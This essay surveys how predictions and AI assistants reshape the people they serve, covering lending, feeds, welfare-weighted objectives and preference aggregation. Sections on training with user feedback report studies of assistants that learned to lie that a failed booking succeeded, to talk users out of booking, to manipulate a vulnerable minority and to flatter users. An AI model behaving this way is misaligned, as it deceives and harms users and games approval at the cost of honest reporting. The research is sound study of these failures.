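Hudson's two oracles take the user's preferences as given, but an assistant that someone talks to every day can change them. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude infers what a person wants from what they type, then acts on that guess by answering a question, drafting a message or narrowing a list of options. The person gets used to the result or approves of it, sometimes by clicking a thumbs-up button. The company can then train the next version on that approval, even though the earlier version helped form the tastes behind it.

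AI assistants are another case of retraining, but here the data include users' judgments of how well the assistant serves them. Those judgments are also the usual measure of users' welfare.

### How a wrong guess becomes right

Song and colleagues point out that algorithms often act as curators, choosing a few options for a person to pick from. In their model, the person's true preferences never change. An invented example shows what can happen if those preferences do change.

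Maya asks an assistant for a recipe every day. She would enjoy 70% of spicy dishes and 60% of mild ones, but the assistant doesn't know this. It tries two dishes of each kind and estimates her liking for each kind with the formula

estimate = (dishes accepted + 1) / (dishes suggested + 2)

Maya happens to turn down both spicy dishes, which someone with her tastes would do 9% of the time. The estimate for spicy food is now 25%. She accepts most of the mild dishes, so the assistant suggests only those from then on. It collects no more data on spicy food, so the estimate stays at 25%. Similarly, a bank collects no data on whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid a loan.

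Maya then gets out of the habit of eating spicy food, and her liking for it falls by a tenth each month. After ten months, she would enjoy only 24% of spicy dishes. If the company now tests the assistant by suggesting spicy dishes to her, she turns down about three in four, so the estimate looks almost perfect, even though it was 45 points too low when the assistant made it.

Her approval doesn't reveal the mistake either. If familiarity has raised her liking for mild food from 60% to 75%, she now accepts more suggestions than she would have if the assistant had correctly offered spicy food from the start.

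### Training on users' approval

Companies have long trained assistants on human ratings, mostly from people they pay. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the ratings come from users. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, as the assistant and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They trained the assistant on those ratings, collected conversations with the new version, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

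In one setting, the assistant tries to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often claimed the booking had gone through, or suggested that the user might not want to travel. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use or theft, and the assistant learned to encourage them.

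The researchers then made only 2% of the users in this second setting reward such encouragement. The assistant learned to recognize them from their background information and gave everyone else proper advice. Training favors this because it raises average approval. Suppose most users approve of good advice 80% of the time, while the 2% approve of good advice 20% of the time and of harmful encouragement 80% of the time. Average approval is 78.8% if everyone gets good advice, and 80% if the 2% get harmful encouragement instead. A company watching the average might see only the 1.2-point improvement and miss the harm to those users.

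Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as before.

The users were simulated, so the experiment measured simulated approval and the assistant's behavior, but not anyone's beliefs or well-being. Williams and colleagues also chose settings where they expected problems, and they call one of those settings unrealistic. Their results show that training on approval can lead a mostly harmless model to manipulate users, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

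A milder problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. In May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

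Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company went ahead. The account describes users' approval and the model's behavior, but it doesn't measure what the update did to anyone's beliefs or well-being. It also can't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

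### What flattery does to people who like it

Researchers call this kind of flattery and excessive agreement *sycophancy*. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of these writers that they were not at fault.

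In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic assistant or a non-sycophantic one. On 7-point scales, people with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the assistant's replies 9% higher and trusted it more.

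This experiment measured approval, beliefs and intentions, but not whether anyone later apologized. Because participants brought their own conflicts, it's also hard to know who was at fault, and some may have been right not to apologize.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 US adults. Most had 12 conversations about personal decisions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the rest used no assistant. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent about as much time with others as before, but the assistant now made them feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared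 with 0.56 for the neutral assistant.

The difference in satisfaction is small, and the three assistants did not differ in their effect on how good or bad people generally felt. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so everyday use may have a smaller effect.

When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three assistants without labels, 54.6% still chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

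### Dependence and regret

A person can also come to want an assistant more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, for example by expressing emotion and personal interest, while others avoided one.

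In the first session, users found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Yet these versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern.

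That is at most an early sign of dependence, because "wanting" here meant the sadness people reported when conversations ended. The study also recorded one behavior, whether people took the time to say goodbye to the assistant on the last day, and 44% did. But the average goodbye rate did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. Questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being showed neither benefit nor harm from relationship-seeking. The clearest lesson for training is that ratings from a first conversation overstate how much people will like such an assistant a month later.

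In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied whether people regret following an assistant's advice. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of the conversations. Signs that a person had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%.

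The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting people's beliefs, value judgments or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when people had taken on false beliefs. It was well below average when people had already acted against their values and noticed the harm, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and then feeling that "it wasn't me".

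These are correlations among people who chose to leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. The study did not measure well-being, and because it analyzed each conversation separately, it missed any regret that people felt later and never mentioned to Claude.

### Whose verdict counts?

When a hospital measures welfare by survival, a forecast doesn't change what survival means, but an assistant can change the standard by which its users judge their own lives. Let u₁ be how a person would have rated an outcome before the assistant influenced them, and u₂ how they rate it afterwards. Averaging u₁ gives each assistant one welfare score and averaging u₂ gives it another, and the two scores can put assistants in opposite orders. The same problem came up with the viewer whose feed turned a mild preference for football into an almost total one.

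*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem in general terms. The assistant's actions can change a person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, which scores everything the assistant does. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one at −100, but seeing it changes him so that he scores each later one at +100. If the assistant adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the total is zero after the second conspiracy theory and positive after the third.

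Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an assistant could have. Four of them differ in which version of the person does the scoring: the person at the start, at each moment, at the end, or a "privileged" version that someone has picked as the right judge, such as the person if they were better informed.

To compare these four, suppose an assistant can prompt Sam to do an activity every week for ten weeks. Sam dislikes it for the first four weeks and would score each of them −1. Then Sam's tastes change, and Sam would score each of the remaining six +1. A week without the activity scores 0. In one version, Sam learns to like running. In the other, Sam gives up evenings with friends to talk to the assistant and gradually starts to feel lost without it.

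| Whose verdict | Total score | Learning to like running | Growing dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam before | −10 | Reject | Reject |
| Sam at each moment | +2 | Accept | Accept |
| Sam afterwards | +10 | Accept | Accept |
| Sam if better informed | Depends on the facts | Probably accept | Probably reject |

The first three verdicts are the same for both stories because the scores are the same. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that the assistant's influence on Bob can seem desirable when the same numbers come with a different story.

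Asking Sam beforehand prevents the dependence but also rules out the running. Asking about the change itself works better, since many people who dislike running would like to become runners, and few people want to become dependent on an assistant. But this requires people to foresee the change. Kirk's participants found the relationship-seeking assistant more engaging from the first day, so someone in Sam's position might well have agreed to use it. A person's initial preferences can also be unhealthy. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who believes in his own unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

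The moment-by-moment verdict depends on how many weeks we count. Over six weeks, Sam's total is −2, and the assistant should do nothing in either story. Over ten weeks, it should go ahead in both. A short horizon isn't safer in general, because some harmful influence brings immediate gains, as when clickbait gets a click now but loses trust later.

Judging the assistant by the later Sam's preferences gives it the most freedom, since any change to Sam is acceptable if Sam approves afterward. Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human ratings comes close to this objective, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

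Only the informed verdict separates the two stories, because it uses facts that the scores leave out. Running improves most people's health, while Kirk's participants got no measurable benefit from a month with a relationship-seeking assistant. Someone still has to decide which facts matter and guess what Sam would conclude from them. Information may not be enough, either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet. Being one wouldn't make him happy, and he would hate the life, but he can know this and still want it.

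Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, which lets an assistant influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no assistant. The rule would protect Sam from dependence, but it would also forbid the running, because the earlier Sam scores it at −10. A penalty on any change in preferences could have the same drawback. They conclude that all eight objectives either allow influence that people may not want or make the assistant too cautious to be useful.

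For cases like Sam's, the informed verdict seems the best of the four. We can only approximate it, for example by telling Sam how other people fared and asking again after a few weeks without the assistant.

### The case for trusting satisfied users

A simpler view is that users' satisfaction is the best evidence available, because users know more about their own lives than any company does, and an "informed" verdict is in practice somebody else's guess about what they would think. Much of the evidence fits this view. Severe cases were rare in Sharma's sample, and ratings fell when people regretted what they had done. In Kirk's trial, the appeal of the relationship-seeking assistant faded without anyone intervening. Three weeks of flattery did not measurably lower people's general well-being, and neither did four weeks of simulated friendship. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings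 may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, and they don't consider deference harmful in itself.

Satisfaction is good evidence as long as people can see what the assistant did, have had time to feel the consequences, and still judge by standards the assistant hasn't distorted. The traveler who thinks a flight is booked can't see what happened. People rating a relationship-seeking assistant on the first day haven't yet felt the consequences. Asking again later would solve both problems, since the traveler will have found out at the airport and the novelty of the friendship will have worn off.

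Asking people again a year later would not help someone whose standards have changed. Most of the people in Sharma's sample who had taken on false beliefs with Claude's help showed no regret, even though some had ended relationships or lost money because of those beliefs. They might still be grateful after a year.

None of this means a company should overrule its users. Sharma and colleagues warn that an assistant that replaces a person's values with its own, even with good intentions, also risks disempowering them. But a company can often get better evidence without deciding what people ought to like. Maya's assistant could have suggested a spicy dish every week or two from the start, while she still enjoyed most of them.

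## Training objectives that count the welfare of those affected

As the bank's penalty on defaults showed, adding a welfare term to the loss makes no difference to plain retraining. The term helps only if the institution can estimate how each decision would affect people. Most proposed objectives start from such an estimate.

### Trading profit for people's gain

In their lending model, Liu and colleagues propose that a bank maximize the gain of a disadvantaged group while limiting its own sacrifice:

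maximize Δμ(b), provided that (highest possible profit − profit at b) < δ

Here b is the share of the group that gets loans, Δμ(b) is the average change in the group's credit scores, and δ is the profit the bank is willing to give up. The bank lends to the share at the peak of the outcome curve, where Δμ(b) is highest, if doing so reduces its profit by no more than δ. Otherwise it lends to the largest share that keeps the lost profit within δ.

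In the earlier example, the group's chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the bank gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. If the bank lends to a share b of the group, starting with those most likely to repay, its profit per member is b − 2.5b² and the group's gain is 75b − 112.5b².

| Profit the bank will give up | Share of the group with loans | Average change in score |
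|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | +10.5 |
| 10% | 26% | +11.9 |
| 45% or more | 33% | +12.5 |

A bank that gives up the first 10% of its profit achieves more than 70% of the possible improvement, because accepting the applicants just below its cut-off costs it very little.

The bank has to know how a loan affects borrowers, because if it is mistaken, trying to help them can leave them worse off than seeking profit would. Suppose a default really lowers a borrower's score by 300 points instead of 150. Borrowers then need an 80% chance of repaying to gain from a loan, which is also the bank's break-even point. A profit-seeking bank would therefore already achieve the best outcome for the group, an average gain of 7.5 points. A bank that lent to a third of the group to help them would reduce that gain to 4.2 points.

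Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, use a weight instead of a cap. The institution approves a person if

(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0

where p is the expected profit from approving them, w is the expected change in their welfare, and α is the weight on welfare, from 0 to 1. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the borrowers who are most profitable also gain the most, so a different weight only moves the cut-off. When profit and welfare diverge, the weight can change which people get a loan.

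Suppose a lender has four applicants. Dana wants a holiday and will repay easily. Eli will repay only after months of late fees. Fay needs to repair the van she works from, but she might default. Gus has an urgent bill and will probably default.

| Applicant | Lender's expected profit | Applicant's expected gain | Approved if α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | +$40 | +$10 | Any value |
| Eli | +$20 | −$30 | 0.4 or less |
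| Fay | −$10 | +$60 | About 0.14 or more |
| Gus | −$50 | +$20 | About 0.71 or more |

With no weight on welfare, the lender approves Dana and Eli, earning $60 while the applicants lose $20 between them. At a weight of 0.25 it also approves Fay, and at 0.5 it turns Eli down. At 0.8 it approves Dana, Fay and Gus, losing $20 while the applicants gain $90. Each change costs the lender more and brings the applicants less than the one before. Approving Fay costs the lender $10 and gains the applicants $60, while approving Gus costs $50 and gains them $20. Rolf and colleagues prove that these diminishing returns are a general feature of the best compromises.

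They found the same pattern in data on 39,817 YouTube videos. They based p on a video's views and w on a classifier's estimate of how unlikely the video was to promote a debunked conspiracy theory. When they started from the videos with the most engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. At a weight of 0.8, raising quality by a further 0.3% meant giving up 5.2% of engagement. They calculated these figures from stored data, so the results don't show how viewers would respond to the new selection.

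Welfare is usually harder to estimate than profit. Rolf and colleagues prove that errors in the two estimates lower the weighted objective by at most

(1 − α) × (average error in p) + α × (average error in w)

In a test on harvesting abalone, a kind of shellfish, "welfare" meant taking older animals, which is more sustainable. Models trained on 33 animals still gave useful compromises, but those trained on 16 estimated welfare so poorly that giving the estimates any weight lowered welfare.

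### Helping the people a decision would change most

The w in this rule is a change caused by the decision, which a risk score does not measure. If Y(1) is a person's outcome with help and Y(0) is their outcome without it, the expected effect of helping someone with features x is

τ(x) = the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with features x

A hospital that had estimated τ would have given radiotherapy to the patients with fast-growing tumors.

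Choosing people by risk can work out worse than choosing them at random. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyzed a trial with 25,167 community college students in New York who had not yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. Half of them, chosen at random, received reminders by text and email. By the priority deadline, 43% of this half had applied, compared with 37% of the other half. The paper then used the trial data to estimate what would have happened if the colleges could remind only half the students.

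| Which half gets reminders | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply on their own | Less than a third |
| A random half | One half |
| Those with the largest effects, according to a flexible model | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects, according to a simpler model | About 75% |

A text message was unlikely to persuade students who were very unlikely to apply, some of whom had already dropped out. The simpler model assumes that reminders add the same amount to everyone's log-odds of applying. If that amount is 0.3, a student's chance rises by 7.4 percentage points if it was 50%, but only by 1.6 points if it was 5% and 1.2 points if it was 95%.

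Effects are harder to estimate than risks because nobody can observe the same student with and without reminders. Even in a trial of this size, the flexible model exaggerated the differences between students. The deadline was also non-binding, so applying on time is only a rough measure of how well the students did.

Targeting people by risk often works better than it did in New York. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that helping the people at highest risk tends to produce more welfare than choosing at random. Choosing people by the estimated effect of helping them could do considerably better if the estimates were accurate enough, even when policymakers gave extra weight to people at high risk, unless that weight was extreme. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe Swiss data in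 which job training tended to help high-risk workers most, so ranking workers by risk and ranking them by effect gave largely the same order. But the employment service had been less likely to send those high-risk workers to the most effective programs.

A rule based on effects can also fail if people change their records to qualify. Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, gives the example of a subsidized program that helps people build credit. An applicant can improve their credit history by joining someone else's established credit card account, without becoming more likely to benefit from the program.

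Suppose the agency accepts anyone whose estimated benefit is at least k, and people are willing to raise their estimates by up to m. The program then admits everyone whose true benefit is at least k − m. If m is the same for everyone, the agency can set k equal to m and admit exactly the people who benefit.

If m differs between groups, no single threshold works for both. In Bong's example, m is 0.90 for one group and 0.35 for the other. A threshold of 0.90 keeps out everyone the program would harm but also excludes members of the second group whose benefit is below 0.55. A threshold of 0.625 admits some people in the first group who would be harmed and still excludes people in the second group whose benefit is below 0.275. Separate thresholds would solve the problem if the agency could use them and knew how easily each group can change its records.

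Bong's measure of welfare leaves out what people spend on changing their records. With a threshold of 0.90, everyone in the first group with a true benefit between 0 and 0.90 has to change their records to get in. What they spend is the same social burden that a high threshold imposes on qualified loan applicants.

### Learning how people respond before choosing a goal

An institution may not know yet which objective it wants. Kim and Perdomo therefore separate learning how people respond from deciding what to aim for. Let p*(x, d) be the true probability of the outcome for a person with features x if the institution makes decision d. The institution estimates this function from data in which it assigned decisions at random. For any loss, it can then use the estimate to calculate the expected loss of each decision for each person and choose the decision with the lowest.

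In the borrowers' example, the function is the curve R(p). A bank could trace this curve by giving randomly chosen forecasts to a sample of borrowers. It could then calculate that p = 1 minimizes squared error and p = 0 minimizes defaults, and compare the two goals without using either forecast on the whole group.

Kim and Perdomo prove that one model can support decisions almost as good as those of the best rule in a chosen class, for every loss in a chosen collection. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of losses, so a school district could collect the data before its board agrees on a goal. The model can be fairly simple even if people's real responses are very complicated.

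Collecting the data is the main obstacle, since a hospital can't withhold a treatment at random once it knows that the treatment saves lives. The method also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own features and the decision about them, so it doesn't cover applicants who change their features to get accepted, or games in which people respond to each other's choices. Finally, an institution can't train a model to improve an outcome it never recorded. A lender that recorded only defaults, for example, could not use its data to reduce borrowers' depression.

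### An auction for correct predictions

People who ask for career advice or a diagnosis mostly want the answer to be right, though some of them need it more than others. Sadi and colleagues therefore maximize

W(h) = the average of v × (1 if h is right about the person, 0 if it is wrong)

where h is the predictor and v is what a correct prediction is worth to that person. If the values were known, the system could simply weight each person's error by v during training. To stop people from exaggerating their values, Sadi and colleagues use an auction:

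1. Each person in the training data bids an amount for a correct prediction.
2. The system trains the predictor, weighting each person's error by their bid.
3. A person who gets a correct prediction pays the lowest bid that would still have secured it. Anyone else pays nothing.

Suppose the system must choose between a rule that is right only about Ivy and one that is right only about Jon and Lea. A correct prediction is worth 5 to Ivy, 3 to Jon and 1 to Lea. If they bid honestly, the system chooses Ivy's rule by 5 to 4, and Ivy pays 4. Jon could win by bidding 6, but he would have to pay 4 for something worth 3 to him. His bid affects whether he wins but not the price, so he has no reason to exaggerate.

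Few people need to pay, because only someone close to the predictor's decision boundary can change their prediction by bidding, and each person's influence shrinks as the training data grow. For a large class of linear predictors, Sadi and colleagues prove that the expected total payment stays below a fixed limit however many people take part. People who use the predictor after training pay nothing. If the method instead classifies people by their nearest neighbors in the data, total payments can grow in proportion to the number of people.

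In tests on US income data, weighting errors by value raised welfare by up to 5% with little loss of accuracy. When the values depended on the outcome being predicted, welfare rose by up to 23% and accuracy fell by 21%. The tests used simulated values instead of real bids, and at most 20 people would have had to pay.

The method assumes that predictions don't change outcomes. If they do, it can have the same problem as ordinary accuracy. When the bank forecasts default for everyone and 96% of borrowers default, this objective counts those borrowers as having gained from a correct prediction. The auction also assumes that everyone prefers a correct prediction to a wrong one, but an applicant who is likely to default may want the bank to be wrong.

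### Ranking by considered preferences

A platform can use the same kind of weighted sum to rank posts by what people say they want:

score = (1 − α) × predicted engagement + α × predicted survey answer

In the Twitter audit, ranking by survey answers alone made feeds less angry but left in many attacks on people's political opponents. A platform can ask about only a few posts, so to rank this way at scale it would have to predict most of the answers. Even accurate predictions would reflect the preferences people have when they answer, and earlier versions of the feed may have changed those preferences.

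*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes counting such changes as a cost. In simplified form, the objective is

engagement − λ × (distance between the preferences the feed would produce and a set of "safe" preferences)

The method learns from data how users' preferences change, so a platform could estimate the effect of a new recommender before launching it. Safe preferences can be defined as those a user started with, or those they would have developed with random recommendations. In simulations, recommenders penalized for moving users away from safe preferences kept users' preferences significantly closer to both.

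These two standards can give different results. The football viewer started with a 60% preference for football, which the retrained feed raised to 90% in a year. A random feed, split evenly between football and cooking, would have lowered it to 51%. The retrained feed therefore shifted the viewer's taste by 30 points from the starting point, and left it 39 points above where the random feed would have. A feed that always showed 60% football would leave the taste unchanged, which is ideal by the first standard but 9 points off by the second.

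The method needs a model of how preferences lead to choices, and no one can check that model by observing preferences directly. Correctly predicting what someone will click on gives some confidence in the model, but different preferences could lead to the same clicks. As in Sam's case, the penalty would also apply to changes that people welcome.

### When the welfare measure is wrong

All these objectives replace welfare with something an institution can record or estimate. The institution can often correct for random errors in that measure. Suppose people's true gains follow a bell curve centered on zero, and the measure adds independent errors with the same distribution. People with an estimated gain of 10 then have a true gain of 5 on average, so the institution can halve its estimates.

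Gaming is harder to correct because the errors depend on the rule. If YouTube used the conspiracy score to rank videos, a channel could reword its videos to get a better score while making the same claims. Training can also teach a model to exploit such gaps. The assistants trained on simulated users' approval learned to say a booking had gone through when it hadn't.

However, profit and accuracy are also imperfect measures of what matters, so leaving welfare out doesn't remove the problem. Ignoring a flawed welfare measure in Rolf and colleagues' rule means setting α to zero, which treats Eli's loss and Fay's gain as if they didn't matter. A small weight is often a sensible compromise. It can achieve much of the available improvement because the first gains in welfare reduce profit only a little, and it gives people less reason to game the measure than a large weight would.

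The weight a measure deserves depends on how well it tracks welfare. Rolf and colleagues checked their YouTube results against 541 videos that people had labeled by hand, and the predicted and actual trade-offs had similar shapes. But the conspiracy score had been trained on those same labels, and it covers only one way a video can be bad for viewers.

### Who sets the weights?

Objectives that don't include welfare also contain weights. Accuracy, for example, gives equal weight to each person's correct prediction. Rolf and colleagues prove that a bank that maximizes profit under demographic parity behaves as if it assigned a positive welfare score to lending to the disadvantaged group and a negative one to lending to the other group. The bank's managers may never have seen or agreed to those scores.

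The auction lets people set their own weights, but someone with little money may be unable to bid what a correct diagnosis is worth to them. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the people who have to pay could come mainly from one social group. They suggest that the system could subsidize the payments.

AI companies face the same question when they train models on people's preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they ask people to compare pairs of replies and train the model on the pooled answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies showing that this method can give too little weight to minority groups.

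Training on pooled comparisons can favor a reply that has less total support when strength of preference is counted. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A with a strength of 1, and 30% prefer reply B with a strength of 5. In the usual statistical model, someone with a preference of strength s chooses their favorite with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The majority choose A 73% of the time, and the minority choose B 99% of the time. A wins 51% of the pooled comparisons, so training favors A. But weighted by strength, B has more support, 1.5 to 0.7. Pooling hides most of the difference in strength because nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time.

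Wojtowicz and colleagues propose estimating each person's or group's preferences separately and then combining them by an explicit rule. They show that if people's preferences have a suitable linear form, each person's welfare is a linear function of the model's overall impact. Developers can then maximize a weighted sum of welfare while limiting how much any person or group loses.

In the example, the model would maximize the total by always giving reply B. Suppose the developers also require that nobody end up more than 0.2 worse off than if a coin toss had chosen the reply. The model should then give B 70% of the time and A 30%.

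People who know about such a rule may exaggerate how strongly they feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a majority vote on each question removes this incentive, but it also ignores how strongly people feel, so A would win. Another method that gives people no reason to exaggerate is to follow the preferences of one randomly chosen person, which would produce B 30% of the time. A single model can reproduce this mixture on average.

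Letting people help choose the weights can make the choice more legitimate, especially if they see the consequences. Few borrowers could say whether α should be 0.25 or 0.5, but borrowers could discuss whether a lender should refuse Eli and lend to Fay. Rolf and colleagues suggest that communities could use their method to compare definitions of welfare in this way. Someone would still have to decide who takes part, and anyone left out would get a weight of zero.

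### Improving people without manipulating them

A system rewarded for better outcomes may also learn to mislead people. Zezulka and Genin object to using predictions to steer decisions, even toward good ends. They imagine an employment service in Graz, Austria, where caseworkers reserve the best training for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment. To help women get places, the modelers label more high-risk women as moderate-risk. The caseworkers eventually notice that the scores have shifted and stop trusting them. They then reserve places for people labeled low-risk, who are more often men, so the modelers' attempt to help women backfires.

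Zezulka and Genin also object that a welfare objective can end a debate too early. If a system only lists the people who should get training according to one set of values, staff with other values can't tell what would be lost by choosing differently. They propose predicting two outcomes for each person, one with help and one without, and letting people decide.

Suppose one training place is available:

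| Worker | Risk of long-term unemployment without training | Risk with training |
|---|---|---|
| Nina | 80% | 70% |
| Omar | 50% | 30% |

Someone who wants to help the neediest person would choose Nina, and someone who wants to prevent the most unemployment would choose Omar. They agree that training would reduce Nina's risk by 10 points and Omar's by 20. If training instead cut Nina's risk to 55%, they would both choose her.

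An ordinary risk score can hide this information because it mixes the two outcomes in whatever proportion past decisions produced. In a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, a history of asthma appeared to lower the risk of death because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A doctor who took the score to mean that these patients were safe without treatment might send them home. Separate predictions for treatment in hospital and at home would prevent that mistake.

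The two predictions are as hard to estimate as the effects in the New York trial. Zezulka and Genin also assume that announcing the predictions doesn't change either one. They consider this realistic when the person who reads the prediction isn't the one who provides the treatment, but the assumption can fail. For example, a doctor who hears that a patient will do well in hospital may take less care.

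The proposal also needs someone with the time and authority to decide. A caseworker can compare Nina and Omar, but a platform ranks far more posts than its staff could discuss. The platform can still openly consider welfare when deciding what to show, without distorting its predictions. An AI assistant can't separate prediction from decision so easily, because its reply both informs and influences the user. An objective that rewards the assistant for good outcomes therefore also needs limits on how it achieves them, such as a rule against deception or a penalty for changing what people want.

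## Measuring what a deployed predictor does to people

An institution has to know how its predictor affects people to give their welfare any weight. Its own records are a poor guide because everyone in them was subject to the same predictor, so they don't show how those people would have fared under another one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that, for the same reason, the records don't generally show how accurate another predictor would be.

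### A loss that accuracy checks miss

Suppose a job center starts showing caseworkers a model's score for each job seeker's chance of finding work within six months. Half the job seekers have high scores and half have low ones. Caseworkers then spend less time getting to know people, and everyone's chance of finding work falls by 5 percentage points. The center retrains the model on the new records.

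| | Before caseworkers saw scores | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring group finds work | 80% | 75% |
| Low-scoring group finds work | 25% | 20% |
| Forecasts calibrated | Yes | Yes |
| Squared loss | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The loss and the AUC don't change. The high-scoring group has become harder to predict, because 75% is closer to an even chance than 80%, and the low-scoring group has become easier to predict by the same amount.

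The center would see that the share of people finding work had fallen from 52.5% to 47.5%. If it checked calibration before retraining, it would also find that the old forecasts were 5 percentage points too high, but a weaker job market could explain both results.

A randomized comparison can separate the effect of the scores from the effect of a weak job market. The center tosses a coin for each job seeker and shows the caseworker the score only if it lands heads. A weak job market hurts both groups equally, so any difference between them comes from the scores or from chance. If each group has 2,000 people, and 47.5% find work with visible scores and 52.5% without, the estimated loss from showing scores is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 8.1.

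### What to randomize

Randomizing access to a tool measures the effect of the whole system, including how staff use the tool. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a large pilot that randomized caseworkers' access to a tool recommending job programs. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so the trial provided little evidence about whether its recommendations were good. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. This is the effect of the whole advising program, and the predictions may have contributed only part of it.

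An institution can randomize the prediction to measure how outcomes respond to different forecasts. It can instead randomize the decision, as in the New York trial of financial aid reminders, to measure the effect of the help.

Comparing outcomes before and after a tool's introduction is easier but less reliable, because other reforms often arrive at the same time and their effects can't easily be separated from the tool's. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. A study described in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* found that judges became more lenient overall, but that white defendants with low or moderate scores benefited more than Black defendants with similar scores. Checking the score's accuracy would not have revealed that gap.

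### Predicting from predictions

An institution that can't run a trial may still be able to learn from its records, provided it saved each prediction. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, propose fitting a second model that treats the prediction as an input. The aim is to estimate

M(x, p) = the average outcome for people with features x if they receive prediction p

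The institution could then put a new predictor's forecasts into M and estimate their effects before using them on anyone. The outcome can be any recorded measure, including a measure of welfare.

The difficulty is that most predictors are deterministic, so two people with the same features always get the same prediction. Suppose a bank always forecasts a default risk of p = 0.5x, where x measures a borrower's debt, and its records show an actual default rate of 0.2x. At least three explanations fit those records perfectly:

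| Explanation | Default rate if the bank halves its forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0.2x, so the forecast has no effect | 0.2x |
| 0.1x + 0.2p, so debt and the forecast both matter | 0.15x |
| 0.4p, so only the forecast matters | 0.1x |

More data of the same kind would not help, because debt and the forecast always change together. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem arises with any deterministic predictor unless the institution can make further assumptions. They identify three situations in which the institution can recover the forecast's effect.

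- **The predictions contain random noise.** People with the same debt then get different forecasts, and differences in their outcomes reveal the effect. This works only for forecasts that the old predictor could have given to similar people.
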